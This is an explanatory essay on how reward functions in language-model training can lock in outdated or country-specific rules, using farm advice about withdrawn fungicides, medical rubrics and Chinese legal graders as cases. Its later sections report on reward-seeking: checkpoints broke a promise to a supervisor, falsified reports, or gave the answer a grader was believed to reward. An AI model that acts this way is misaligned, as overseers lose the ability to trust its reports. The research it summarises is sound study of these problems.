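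The pesticide category can affect training even though it is worth only 0.6 of a possible 3.0 points, because GRPO rescales the scores within each group by their standard deviation. If the category had been worth 0.06 points and the answers still differed in nothing else, the advantages would again have been +1.22, 0 and −1.22. The category's weight matters only when the answers also differ in other ways.

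In practice they usually do. Suppose the register answer also gives three cultural practices and three timing terms, while the other two answers give one of each. The three categories then total 0.95 for the answer with three fungicides, 0.65 for the azoxystrobin answer and 0.90 for the register answer. The advantages become about +0.89, −1.40 and +0.51, so training now reinforces the register answer too. A lawful answer can make up the lost points with good advice about spacing and sanitation. But it would score higher still if it added three names from the list, so over many rounds the reward pushes the model towards adding them.

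The pesticide score reaches its maximum at three terms, so an answer with ten fungicides earns no more from this category than one with three. Once all three answers to a question contain at least three terms, the category stops affecting the result.

### What the count leaves out

The list scores legal and illegal advice alike. An answer containing the words "fungicide", "copper" and "azoxystrobin" earns 0.6, the same as one naming chlorothalonil, mancozeb and benomyl. So does "a copper fungicide such as Bordeaux mixture", which names one product but contains three listed terms. The register answer would rise from 0 to 0.3 if it told the grower to look for an authorised "fungicide". A model could therefore earn every point in the category without recommending a product that its user cannot legally spray.

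The reward's effect depends on which pesticide names the model already tends to produce. A model trained on a lot of text about early blight has probably often seen the disease mentioned with chlorothalonil and mancozeb, as in the reference answer above. If it produces those names most readily, it will earn its points by using them. The reward then strengthens the model's habit of naming chlorothalonil, even though it doesn't single out that pesticide, and no other part of the reward counteracts this.

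A lawful substance that is missing from the list gets no reward. An organic grower might use *Bacillus subtilis*, a bacterium sold as a treatment for fungal disease. Unless it is among the four terms that the appendix does not print, an answer recommending it by name alone would score the same as one recommending nothing. New substances are especially likely to be missing because a regulator may approve them after the list is written, so a fixed list can become outdated through approvals as well as bans.

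The count also doesn't measure whether the treatment would work. As the appendix describes it, the program compares diagnoses with the reference answer but scores treatments only by counting terms. The disease list includes mosaic virus and yellow leaf curl virus, and an answer that recommended three listed fungicides for either one would still earn 0.6, even though fungicides don't work on viruses. Naming a pesticide that kills spider mites would earn nothing in an answer about mites, because the printed terms cover only fungal and bacterial disease. A legality check would not have fixed these cases, which an agronomist would have objected to without knowing any pesticide law.

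Counting listed terms also rewards warnings as much as recommendations. "Do not use chlorothalonil, mancozeb or benomyl, which are no longer approved in the EU" contains three listed terms and would earn 0.6. This happens to help a model that warns its users, but it also means that a high pesticide score is not proof of bad advice. Anyone who wanted to measure what Agri-R1 recommends would have to read its answers.

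The model's training instructions also favour chemical treatment. For questions about control, they set out four steps, the third of which is to outline the choice and timing of chemical treatment, including types of fungicide and intervals between sprays. They do not tell the model to consider where the grower is or what is registered there. The reference answers favour chemicals too. If Agri-R1 recommended chlorothalonil to a Spanish grower, the word list would therefore be one likely contributor among several.

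### Gaps and contradictions in the published reward

The pesticide list has 16 terms according to the appendix, but only 12 are printed there. Across all four treatment categories, the stated total is 55 and the appendix prints 34. The missing terms could change some of the scores above. If "pesticide" is one of them, an answer that used the word while referring the grower to the register would earn 0.3. But the missing terms could not tie the printed names to a country or a date.

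The main text and the appendix also list different categories. The formula in the main text includes biological control, where the appendix has application methods. Advice for growers who use living organisms instead of chemicals could therefore earn points in its own category under the formula, but under the appendix it would have to earn them through general words such as "spray".

One of the worked examples for diagnosis contradicts the synonym list. For a tomato with early blight, Zhang and colleagues give the answer "tomato plant with alternaria leaf spot" 1.82 points, treating it as a near miss. But they list "alternaria leaf spot" as an exact synonym for early blight, so under their rules the answer should earn the full 2.0. This small error suggests that the appendix describes the program imprecisely in places.

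Zhang and colleagues have made their code and data public, and the training code is a more reliable guide than the appendix to which terms counted towards the reward. They released a second version of the paper on 13 April 2026. Its abstract still describes the reward as a combination of specialist word lists and approximate matching, but raises the reported relative gain in disease recognition from 23.2 to 27.9 per cent.

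### What the results measured

In the January version, Agri-R1 recognised the disease correctly in 72.5 per cent of cases, against 58.8 per cent for the same kind of model after ordinary supervised training. It identified the crop in 92.6 per cent of cases. These figures are probably slightly too high, because Zhang and colleagues saved the model at intervals during training and kept the version that scored best on the same test they used to report its accuracy.

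The gains were uneven across crops. On tomatoes, which made up 37 per cent of the data, crop recognition was 96 per cent after GRPO and 91 per cent after supervised training. On cherries, which made up just over 1 per cent, it was 32 per cent after GRPO and 91 per cent after supervised training. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the far greater number of apple photographs, which biased the model towards answering "apple" even when the photograph showed a related plant. The same imbalance could affect advice, because the model would have been rewarded far more often for advice on treating tomatoes and apples than for advice on rarer crops.

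The results closest to pesticide advice come from open questions about disease, where Zhang and colleagues report a relative gain of 33.3 per cent. They compared versions of the model on 20 such questions and found the largest improvement, 61 per cent, on the most complex ones. In one example, the full model's answer scored 8.0 out of 10 and a simpler version's scored 7.0. They preferred the full model's answer for its precise quantities because farmers and technicians need exact instructions, but such instructions are also the most likely to depend on a local label.

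The collection these questions come from has its own scoring method, which *A Multimodal Benchmark Dataset and Model for Crop Disease Diagnosis* describes as a mix of keyword detection and marking by GPT-4. A model trained to produce keywords will tend to do better on a test that looks for them. Where the reference answer recommends chlorothalonil, a marker that compares the two answers would give the model credit for naming it too, so the test cannot reveal an omission it shares with the reward.

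Zhang and colleagues also tried the model on an outside multiple-choice test, where it scored 66.1 per cent, compared with 40.0 per cent for supervised training and 59.8 per cent for GRPO without the explicit reasoning. Gauba, Pi and colleagues (2025) drew the questions, published in *AgMMU*, from 116,231 conversations between growers and advisers of the Cooperative Extension, the public farm-advice service in the United States. This is a stronger test of how well the model handles unfamiliar material, because its makers did not help design the reward. But the advisers were answering American growers, so when a question depends on what to spray, the correct choice is the one that suited the United States at the time. A model could do well on the test and still be wrong for growers elsewhere.

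None of these measurements covers whether the advice was legal. They do not show how often Agri-R1 named chlorothalonil, whether it did so more often after training, or whether its answers changed when the grower mentioned a country. The published reward gave points for naming a withdrawn fungicide, but measuring how much the model learned from those points would require a separate experiment that put the same questions to it before and after GRPO.

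Zhang and colleagues list a lack of "temporal" modelling among their limitations, but they mean the way a disease develops over time. In April 2026 the same group came nearer to the problem of changing rules. In *Agri-CPJ*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that diagnoses crop disease without any further training, partly because a fine-tuned model's knowledge is "frozen at training time". They are concerned with newly discovered diseases and unfamiliar crop varieties, not pesticide law, but a trained model also goes out of date when a fungicide loses its approval. They consider retraining more than most farm-advice services can readily afford.

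### Why designers choose word lists

Despite these weaknesses, scoring farming advice by counting words is attractive mainly because it is simple. *WeedExpert-R1* (2026), which describes a model for finding weeds in photographs, explains that a reward function that checks answers directly simplifies training by removing the need for a separate reward model. Such a function is also easy to add. SWIFT, a software library for training models, has a built-in reward for format, and its *Complete Multimodal GRPO Experiment Workflow* shows developers how to add their own reward for accuracy by placing a function in a plugin file. The guide's example checks whether a model has correctly counted the objects in a picture.

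Scoring with a word list saves more as the number of answers grows. Agri-R1's training ran for 3,027 steps with a batch of 160, which makes at least 480,000 answers to score, and about three times as many if the 160 refers to questions rather than answers. The whole run took 98 hours on four processors. A program can search half a million short answers for a few dozen terms at almost no cost, whereas using a large model to score each one would add substantial expense and slow training.

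A word list also gives the same answer the same score every time, while the score from a model acting as judge can be affected by things unrelated to quality. In early trials of Agri-CPJ, the judge kept choosing longer answers even when shorter ones were more accurate. After the developers removed length from its criteria, the share of wrong choices caused by this bias fell from about 12 per cent to 5 per cent. A word list also favours longer answers, because they have more chances to include a listed term, but the limit of three terms makes the effect milder.

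Partial credit also helps in GRPO. If an answer to an open question could only be scored right or wrong, all three answers would often get the same score, and the model would learn nothing from the question. With four categories and several levels in each, the scores will usually differ. Zhang and colleagues present this as an improvement on medical models trained with all-or-nothing rewards, which they consider too rigid for the many ways people describe plant disease.

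Using a word list also makes the scores hard to dispute. If someone asks why an answer earned 0.45 for pesticides, the designer can point to the two terms in it without having to defend a judgement about whether the advice was good. That judgement was made earlier, when somebody decided which terms belong on the list. Once the program produces scores to two decimal places, that decision looks like a technical detail, and a reviewer who recalculates every score will find them all correct even if the terms were badly chosen.

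*Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (2026) describes a medical model, also trained with GRPO, whose reward uses exact matching only when the right answer has a fixed form. When the reward has to compare the meaning of two answers, it uses another language model as the judge. Agri-R1 uses word lists to score both the names of crop diseases, which are close to a fixed form, and advice on controlling those diseases, which would call for a judge under this approach.

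A judge would have caught some of the errors described above, because it could recognise that a fungicide does not cure a virus or that an answer warned against chlorothalonil instead of recommending it. For the question about early blight, however, the judge would have compared the model's answer with a reference that recommends chlorothalonil and mancozeb. Unless it was also given the grower's location and the products registered there, it would probably have given the unlawful answer a high mark, as GPT-4 did when it scored the example 9.0 out of 10.

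## Rewards built from rubrics and graders

Developers who want to reward good answers to open questions often give a grader model a rubric, because a language model that reads the whole answer can usually distinguish a recommendation from a warning, which a word list cannot do. A rule that holds only in one country can enter such a reward through a criterion in the rubric, where anyone who reads the rubric can find it. The rule can also come from what the grader learned in training, in which case no document records it.

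### From a reference answer to weighted criteria

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write most of their rubrics because few expert-written rubrics existed. The reference answer to each question stood in for an expert's judgement, and the models sorted their criteria into four categories. Essential criteria cover facts and safety checks without which an answer is invalid. Important criteria cover reasoning and completeness, optional criteria cover helpful extras, and pitfall criteria describe common mistakes.

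During training, a model with about seven billion parameters generated 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, graded them. When the grader checks each criterion separately, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met, $\sum_j w_j c_j / \sum_j w_j$. Pitfall criteria have a weight of 0.9 and are worded positively, such as "avoids misinformation", so an answer earns the points by avoiding the mistake. The user's country and the date can affect the score only if the question mentions them and a criterion depends on them.

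Reference answers make rubrics better. On HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, a model scored 35.9 per cent when trained on rubrics based on reference answers and 32.0 per cent when trained on rubrics written without them. But any assumption in a reference answer can become a requirement in the rubric.

In one of the published medical examples, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents, then recommends starting with about 150 over the first four hours. It describes this dose as in line with "safe clinical guidelines" but does not name a guideline, country or year. The rubric makes recommending about 150 milliequivalents an essential criterion and omits the mention of guidelines. An answer based on another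 hospital's protocol would fail that criterion, even if that protocol were equally sound.

The writing model's instructions make this more likely because they require each criterion to be self-contained, so that a grader can apply it without looking anything up. This helps a small, cheap grader, but it favours criteria that name a product over criteria such as "recommends a product authorised where the grower lives", which nobody can apply without a register.

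### A rubric for tomato early blight

A model following the same instructions might turn the reference answer on early blight in Agri-R1's data into a rubric like the invented one below. The last two columns score two answers to a grower in Spain. Both recommend rotation, clearing debris and protective gear. One names the two fungicides and the interval, while the other tells the grower to choose a fungicide the national register lists for tomatoes and follow the interval on its label.

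| Criterion | Category | Weight | Names the fungicides | Refers to the register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends spraying chlorothalonil or mancozeb | Essential | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| States that sprays should be repeated every 7 to 10 days | Important | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends rotating crops and removing infected debris | Important | 0.7 | Met | Met |
| Mentions protective gear | Optional | 0.3 | Met | Met |
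| Avoids relying on cultural practices alone | Pitfall | 0.9 | Met | Met |
| **Reward** | | | **1.00** | **0.53** |

If 12 of the 16 answers in a group name the fungicides and four refer to the register, GRPO gives each of the 12 an advantage of about +0.58 and each of the four about −1.73. Training then pushes the model away from referring to the register, which is the lawful answer.

The rubric does not mention the law, a country or a date. Its essential criterion reflects a place and time when growers could spray those two products. The interval does too, because it comes from the labels of particular products. The warning against chlorothalonil that earned points from Agri-R1's word list would fail this rubric's most heavily weighted criterion.

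### Foreign rules in medical rubrics

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such hidden assumptions affect scores. It used 79 HealthBench conversations, with two Japanese versions of their roughly 1,000 criteria. One version was a plain machine translation. For the other, a language model drafted criteria adapted to Japanese drugs, guidelines and health services, and doctors reviewed and revised the draft.

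In 44 cases the conversation was identical in both versions, so a grader could score the same answers against both sets of criteria. Its verdict changed on 17.7 per cent of the criteria whose text differed, and on 25.5 per cent of criteria adapted specifically to Japan. Some of the changes were noise, since verdicts also changed on 7.3 per cent of criteria with identical text.

The clearest example is a conversation about chest pain, originally in Brazilian Portuguese. The translated rubric awarded nine points for telling the user to call the Brazilian emergency numbers. None of the 54 answers, three from each of 18 models, met this criterion. When the criterion instead specified 119, the Japanese number, 48 of them met it. The original criterion was correct for a Brazilian user and became wrong only when the conversation was moved to Japan.

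If the Brazilian criterion had been used as a reward, it would have had no effect at first, because every answer failed it and GRPO uses only score differences within a group of answers. Once one answer in a group gave a Brazilian number, that answer would have scored nine points higher than the rest.

Average scores hid most of this. They differed by only 0.027 between the two versions, and the ranking of the models barely changed, partly because points gained on some criteria offset points lost on others. A developer who looked only at averages would probably have concluded that the translated rubric was good enough.

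These criteria can also become outdated, since some depend on guidelines that change, such as Japan's 2025 guidelines on high blood pressure. According to *GAPS* (2025), which proposes generating medical rubrics from authoritative guidelines, HealthBench does not formally link its criteria to the medical evidence, so when a guideline changes, nobody can simply look up which criteria depended on it. Gunjal and colleagues trained one of their models on HealthBench's own criteria, so this problem already affects rewards as well as tests.

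### A grader that checks the law from memory

A grader often has to judge points that the rubric does not spell out. Unilaw-R1, a model for Chinese legal questions, shows how much this can leave to the grader's memory. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unilaw-R1*, trained it with GRPO on multiple-choice exam questions, using the reward

$$R = 0.9\,R_{\text{accuracy}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{legal}}$$

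Accuracy and format are each scored 0 or 1. A second language model scores legal validity as 0, 1 or 2 by judging whether the reasoning agrees with the expected answer and meets a set of legal criteria. One criterion is that the cited articles and their content should match the official texts.

The paper does not indicate that the grader receives the official texts. It describes the grader as working from the criteria, the model's reasoning and a standard answer, which suggests that the grader checks citations against whatever law it learned in training. The paper does not print the full grading prompt, but a closely related prompt, for rewriting the reasoning, also requires citations to match the official texts and supplies only the question, the reasoning and the answer. The published code could show whether the grader receives the texts.

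That memory was probably weak, since the grader, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered only 29.9 per cent of Cai and colleagues' own test questions correctly. It is the same seven-billion-parameter model from which they built Unilaw-R1. When grading, it was given the correct option, and adding the legal reward made training faster and the final model more accurate. But knowing the correct option does not help much in deciding whether the reasoning quotes the right version of an article.

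The standard answers are old too. Most of the questions come from JEC-QA, a collection published in early 2020, and others from exams held between 2015 and 2021. China's Civil Code took effect on 1 January 2021 and replaced nine earlier laws, including those on contracts and marriage. The Code kept many of their rules, but not all. Since 2021, for example, a couple divorcing by agreement has had to wait 30 days, during which either can withdraw. The accuracy reward would still favour the old answer to a question about this, regardless of the grader's training data.

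Legal validity contributes at most 0.2 of a possible 1.2 points. Its influence grows during training, however, because once every answer in a group chooses the right option in the right format, only the legal validity score still differs between them.

Giving the grader an up-to-date reference is only a partial remedy, because graders do not always follow it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 graders to mark strictly by the reference. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a grader fell from 98.5 to 49.8 per cent when the replacements were random. It often rejected answers that matched the reference. The problem almost disappeared when the replacement agreed with what a grader had learned in training, so the graders could follow the instructions but relied more on that learning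 than on the reference.

A firmer instruction reduced GPT-4o's loss on those questions from 48.7 to 34.1 percentage points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points.

These figures probably overstate the risk from changes in the law. Many of the random replacements were absurd, and plausible ones caused much smaller losses. A new pesticide rule is usually as plausible as the old one. Graders also followed the reference more often on facts that change quickly, and GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points. But developers often choose small or older graders to save money, and a grader that learned mancozeb as a standard treatment might still reject a corrected reference.

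A grader can miss legal errors even when it has the correct analysis. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis when it marked AI-written answers to the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. It still rated the answers' use of legal provisions far more highly than the human examiners did, and overlooked many of the weaknesses they found.

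### Citing a statute that has changed

Some rubrics score citations directly. In *LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a separate project on Chinese law, a grader marks each answer from 0 to 1 for its use of statutes. The phrase "according to relevant law" earns very little. Naming the law earns more, and naming both the law and the article number earns a high mark. The highest mark goes to an answer that also states what the article provides.

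This is a sensible way to discourage vague answers, and it contains no legal rule that could go out of date. But the grader receives only the question and the answer, without a reference or the text of the statute. Its instructions include assessing accuracy, but not checking whether the cited version is still in force.

Article 17 of China's Criminal Law sets the age of criminal responsibility. Until March 2021, nobody under 14 could be held responsible. An amendment then lowered the limit to 12 for a few very serious crimes. An answer that cites Article 17 and gives 14 as the absolute minimum names the right law and article but states an outdated rule. It still fits the description of a top-scoring answer, and only a grader that took the amendment into account would mark it down. An answer that says the age depends on the current law and recommends checking it would score poorly.

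LexReward also includes a style reward, which compares an answer's wording with 1,000 real Chinese judgments. It measures how closely the frequencies of legal terms match, and what share of the answer's three- to six-word phrases appear in at least ten of the judgments. If a legislature renames an offence, the new name will match poorly until developers add enough recent judgments. The style reward therefore works partly like a word list whose date depends on which judgments the developers chose.

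The project then trained reward models on the rubrics' scores. When the reward model for legal content graded a model's answers, the model's average score on five legal tasks rose from 60.6 to 66.7. Replacing the original grader with one that uses the amended law does not change a reward model already trained on the old scores. Developers would have to score the answers again and retrain the reward model.

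### When a criterion leaves the rule to the grader

A rubric writer who tries to avoid outdated rules by using general criteria, such as "follows best practice", leaves the grader to decide what best practice is. For early blight, one grader may use American advice and expect chlorothalonil, while another uses European advice and rejects it. Both would be applying the criterion as written. Gunjal and colleagues gave every question the same few general criteria, including one for correct information, and found that this worked less well than rubrics written for each question.

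*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how often graders disagree about general rules. The researchers adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and asked five open models whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule requiring answers to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one disagreed in more than 85 per cent.

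They scored the disagreement with entropy:

$$D = -\sum_{y} P(y)\log_2 P(y)$$

Here $P(y)$ is the share of graders giving verdict $y$. If all five agree, $D$ is 0. A four-to-one split gives about 0.72, and a three-to-two split about 0.97.

He and colleagues tested two remedies modelled on how legal systems deal with unclear statutes. The first was to tell the graders how to interpret a rule. They wrote 12 instructions based on principles that courts use, such as reading a rule narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose, and tried these on the five rules that caused the most disagreement. Graders given no instruction disagreed the most, or nearly the most, on all five rules, but different instructions helped on different rules.

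The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. A model proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those that reduced disagreement when a single grader applied all 12 ways of reading. "Minimize overall threats to humanity" became "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", and average entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033. Rewriting sometimes changed the meaning. One rule originally required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture. The new version only required that they not "promote or condone" it, so an answer could comply by saying nothing about torture.

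Both remedies aim to make graders more consistent, but graders can agree on a rule that is out of date. Rewriting "follows best practice" as "recommends chlorothalonil or mancozeb" would remove nearly all disagreement about early blight and make the reward wrong for every grower in the EU. "Recommends only products authorised for tomatoes in the grower's country today" is just as precise and would be right for all of them, but a grader needs the country's current register of authorised products to apply it.

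### What a reward model keeps from its annotators

A learned reward model has no written criterion to edit, so correcting an outdated or country-specific rule means collecting new comparisons and retraining it. If it was trained on the 2018 preferences of American advisers who favoured answers naming the fungicide chlorothalonil, it would keep scoring such answers highly for Spanish growers, even after the EU withdrew the chemical's approval.

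Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) show in *SEAL* how strongly comparisons can change a reward model. They labelled answers for features such as harmlessness and eloquence, then used regression to estimate how many points each feature added to the score. Before training on 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, the reward model scored harmless text 0.85 points lower than harmful text, other things being equal. After training, it scored harmless text 2.09 points higher.

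Such comparisons stay in use for years. Anthropic released this set in 2022, and developers were still downloading it about 108,000 times a month in August 2024. A reward model trained on it today learns from choices people made in 2022 or earlier.

In 26 per cent of pairs, the reward model gave the higher score to the answer the annotators had rejected. Revel and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as an independent judge, and it also tended to disagree with the annotators on these pairs. The researchers attribute part of the mismatch to ambiguous comparisons. Because of this mismatch, a developer cannot work out what a reward model favours just by knowing where and when its annotators lived.

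Telling the reward model whose views to apply is also not enough. Elle (2025) found in *Reward Model Perspectives* that reward models reflected the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, and that prompting them to adopt a group's preferences did not overcome this. Those tests involved controversial topics. A reward model might adjust more easily to a clear legal difference between countries, but a developer would need to test that before relying on it.

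### Asking for the period, the region and the authority

*Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for farm-advice models in which every item on farm policy states the responsible authority and the period and region to which the item applies. Answers about policy should identify the authority and any conditions on timing. Answers about pesticides should cite labels or official material and remind growers to follow local rules. The proposal also excludes expired policies from the training data.

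Its scoring sheet is less specific. Experts mark each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including accuracy and safety, and safety includes avoiding "illegal pesticides". The sheet does not specify which country's law applies, so an expert who overlooked the region attached to the question could still apply the wrong one. Li and colleagues present an evaluation plan without results, and they intend the marks for testing, not as a training reward.

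Under the same idea, the essential criterion in the early blight rubric could become "states the country and date to which the pesticide advice applies, and names the authority that approves products there". The answer that names chlorothalonil and mancozeb without a country would then fall from 1.00 to 0.72. The answer that refers to the register would rise from 0.53 to 0.81 if it named Spain, the date and the agriculture ministry.

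Even a small grader could apply this criterion, because it only has to check whether the answer contains the three details, not whether they are true. The sentence "As of December 2026, Spain's agriculture ministry authorises chlorothalonil on tomatoes" would meet the criterion even if it were false, and a grader without the register could check the claim only against what it learned in training.

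## How a rewarded habit spreads and outlasts its reason

Deleting an outdated rule from a rubric does not stop a model already trained on that rubric from following the rule. The habit can also spread to answers to questions that the reward never covered. A later model can pick it up if its developers train it on the first model's answers, and so can a model that another company builds from the first.

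### Why deleting the criterion is not enough

If a developer removes the points for naming the fungicide chlorothalonil and continues training with GRPO, answers that name it will score no higher than answers that don't. Training then stops strengthening the habit but does little to weaken it, so the model will probably keep naming chlorothalonil about as often as before.

The developer could go further and penalise the name. But GRPO only compares answers within a group, so the penalty has no effect when every answer in the group contains the name. If the model names chlorothalonil in 95 per cent of its answers, this will happen in about 44 per cent of groups of 16 ($0.95^{16} \approx 0.44$) and about 86 per cent of groups of three, the size used in Agri-R1. GRPO also limits how far the model drifts from its starting point, which makes the habit harder to remove if the developer starts from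 the model that has it.

Supervised training avoids this problem because the developer supplies a better answer instead of waiting for the model to write one. But supervised examples often come from another model, which may have the same habit.

### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such habit. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increases did not seem alarming at the time.

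A few months later, GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, and OpenAI found that most of the goblins appeared in responses to users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". The model's instructions for this personality were to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin". Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

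The instructions explained part of this. To find the rest, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers with and without creature words that the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers without them in 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets. The reward was meant to encourage a playful style, and metaphors about creatures happened to score well.

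OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt. Yet during training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the instructions as with them. Mentions can grow at the same rate in both cases and still be concentrated in Nerdy responses. For example, if they double from 80 to 160 per thousand responses with the instructions, and from 1 to 2 per thousand without them, they are still far more common in Nerdy responses.

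The habit then passed to another model through its training data. OpenAI explains that developers may reuse answers from reinforcement learning as supervised examples, and that training on examples with a verbal tic makes a model more likely to produce it. The supervised data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

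In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures, and it filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause of the habit. That model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that suppressed these mentions, but the habit was still in the model's parameters. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the mentions back.

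OpenAI's account doesn't include a comparison with a model that had the same training without the Nerdy reward, so it cannot show how much of the spread the reward caused. The company concludes only that the evidence suggests transfer from the Nerdy training, though the timing, the scores and the contents of the training data all support that conclusion.

### From goblins to fungicides

A rewarded word can spread as "goblin" did, whatever the word means. A model uses the same parameters to answer every question, so a reward for naming chlorothalonil to American growers could also make the model name it more often to Spanish ones. Any reward that varies by country carries this risk. If developers then reused the model's advice on early blight as supervised examples, the next model could learn to recommend chlorothalonil even if its own rubric never mentioned the fungicide. A regulator might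 also withdraw a pesticide when the next model is already in training, just as OpenAI found the cause of the goblins too late for GPT-5.5.

Legal rules should spread more slowly than goblin metaphors, because a legal rule can produce wrong answers and other parts of training may push the model towards the right ones. When the model recommends a pesticide, for example, its pretraining data may include the EU's decision on chlorothalonil, the question may mention Spain, and another reward may check facts. Little else in training works against a goblin metaphor, because it is rarely false. OpenAI's figures are therefore a poor guide to how far a legal rule would spread.

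An outdated legal rule is harder to notice than the goblins were. People reported the goblins because a goblin is strange in an answer about software. Chlorothalonil looks normal in an answer about tomato blight, so only a reader who knows which pesticides are approved locally will see the mistake.

It is also harder to filter out. OpenAI could discard examples that mention goblins and lose almost nothing of value, but it found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Pesticide names pose the same problem, since deleting every example that contains "chlorothalonil" would also remove lawful advice and useful warnings.

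### Following the rule or following the grader

A model that keeps naming chlorothalonil may have learned only a habit of using the word, or it may have learned more generally to give whatever answer the grader is likely to reward. In the second case, teaching it the current law might not change its answer. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the more general tendency reward-seeking and measure it in OpenAI models. The work was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

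They changed what a model "believed" about its grader by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and transcripts of meetings, all written as if some claim were true. In one copy of the model, the documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the Python programming language) and another authority that prefers ordinary loops. A second copy trained on documents with the two preferences swapped. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

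$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $R$ is the share of answers with feature $f$, such as list comprehensions. $G$ is the grader, $D$ is the other authority, and the subscripts show whether each prefers the feature or its opposite. If 70 per cent of the first copy's answers use comprehensions and 30 per cent of the second copy's do, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour.

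The other authority was either the users of AI models, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. For EU law, the researchers invented regulations such as a "Digital Code Clarity Act", which required a particular coding style in all software used in member states. They expected EU law to have the least influence and included it as a baseline.

An earlier version of the test failed because its documents included only one authority. The researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that EU law favoured comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support EU law and started using comprehensions, so the researchers could not tell whose preference it was following. The later version removes that ambiguity by putting two authorities in direct conflict.

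The main experiment used four checkpoints, which are saved stages of a model, from a training run for OpenAI's o3. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the grader's advantages over users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law all grew between the earliest checkpoint and the latest. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less. The growth was clear on two of the four tests the researchers examined most closely and mixed on the other two.

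Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed that tool to finish its task. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, and the other copy's documents swapped these two preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in percentage points |
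|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before training on any of the documents. The striking change was therefore that the copy trained on documents describing a grader that rewards honesty mostly kept its promise. A second test, about falsifying regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, gives a simpler example. The prompt contained a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. When the user asked for a random odd number, a late checkpoint of the model answered 4.

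Training a model to cheat on programming tests also increased the gap. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, it rose from 33 to 86 percentage points on one feature of coding style. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, it rose only from 2 to 15.

If these results extend to legal questions, a model could have the current pesticide rule in its training data and still give the old one because it predicts that the grader will reward that answer. But the late checkpoint's response to a grader that rewards honesty suggests that such a model might drop an outdated rule fairly easily once its training data included evidence that graders no longer reward it. Nobody has tested this with a real legal rule.

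The evidence that the grader's influence grows comes from only one training run, and the checkpoints had no safety training, so they differ from the o3 that OpenAI released. Most of the tests were short programming tasks. The invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways, and the models did not always recall them. Most importantly, the results for EU law concern a made-up act about coding style, so they don't show that a model would ignore a real ban on a pesticide.

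### China's keyword lists

China's regulation of generative AI is an example of country-specific rules that developers build into models. Providers must keep their models from producing certain political content, including anything that incites subversion or "damages national image". These rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so a model that follows them when answering a user in Japan is applying them outside their scope.

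*Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, sets out how providers should comply. It tells them to keep a comprehensive library of keywords and update it promptly. It recommends at least 10,000 keywords and an update at least once a week, but missing these targets does not affect a provider's overall assessment. The committee also recommends monthly updates to the question banks that providers use to test their models.

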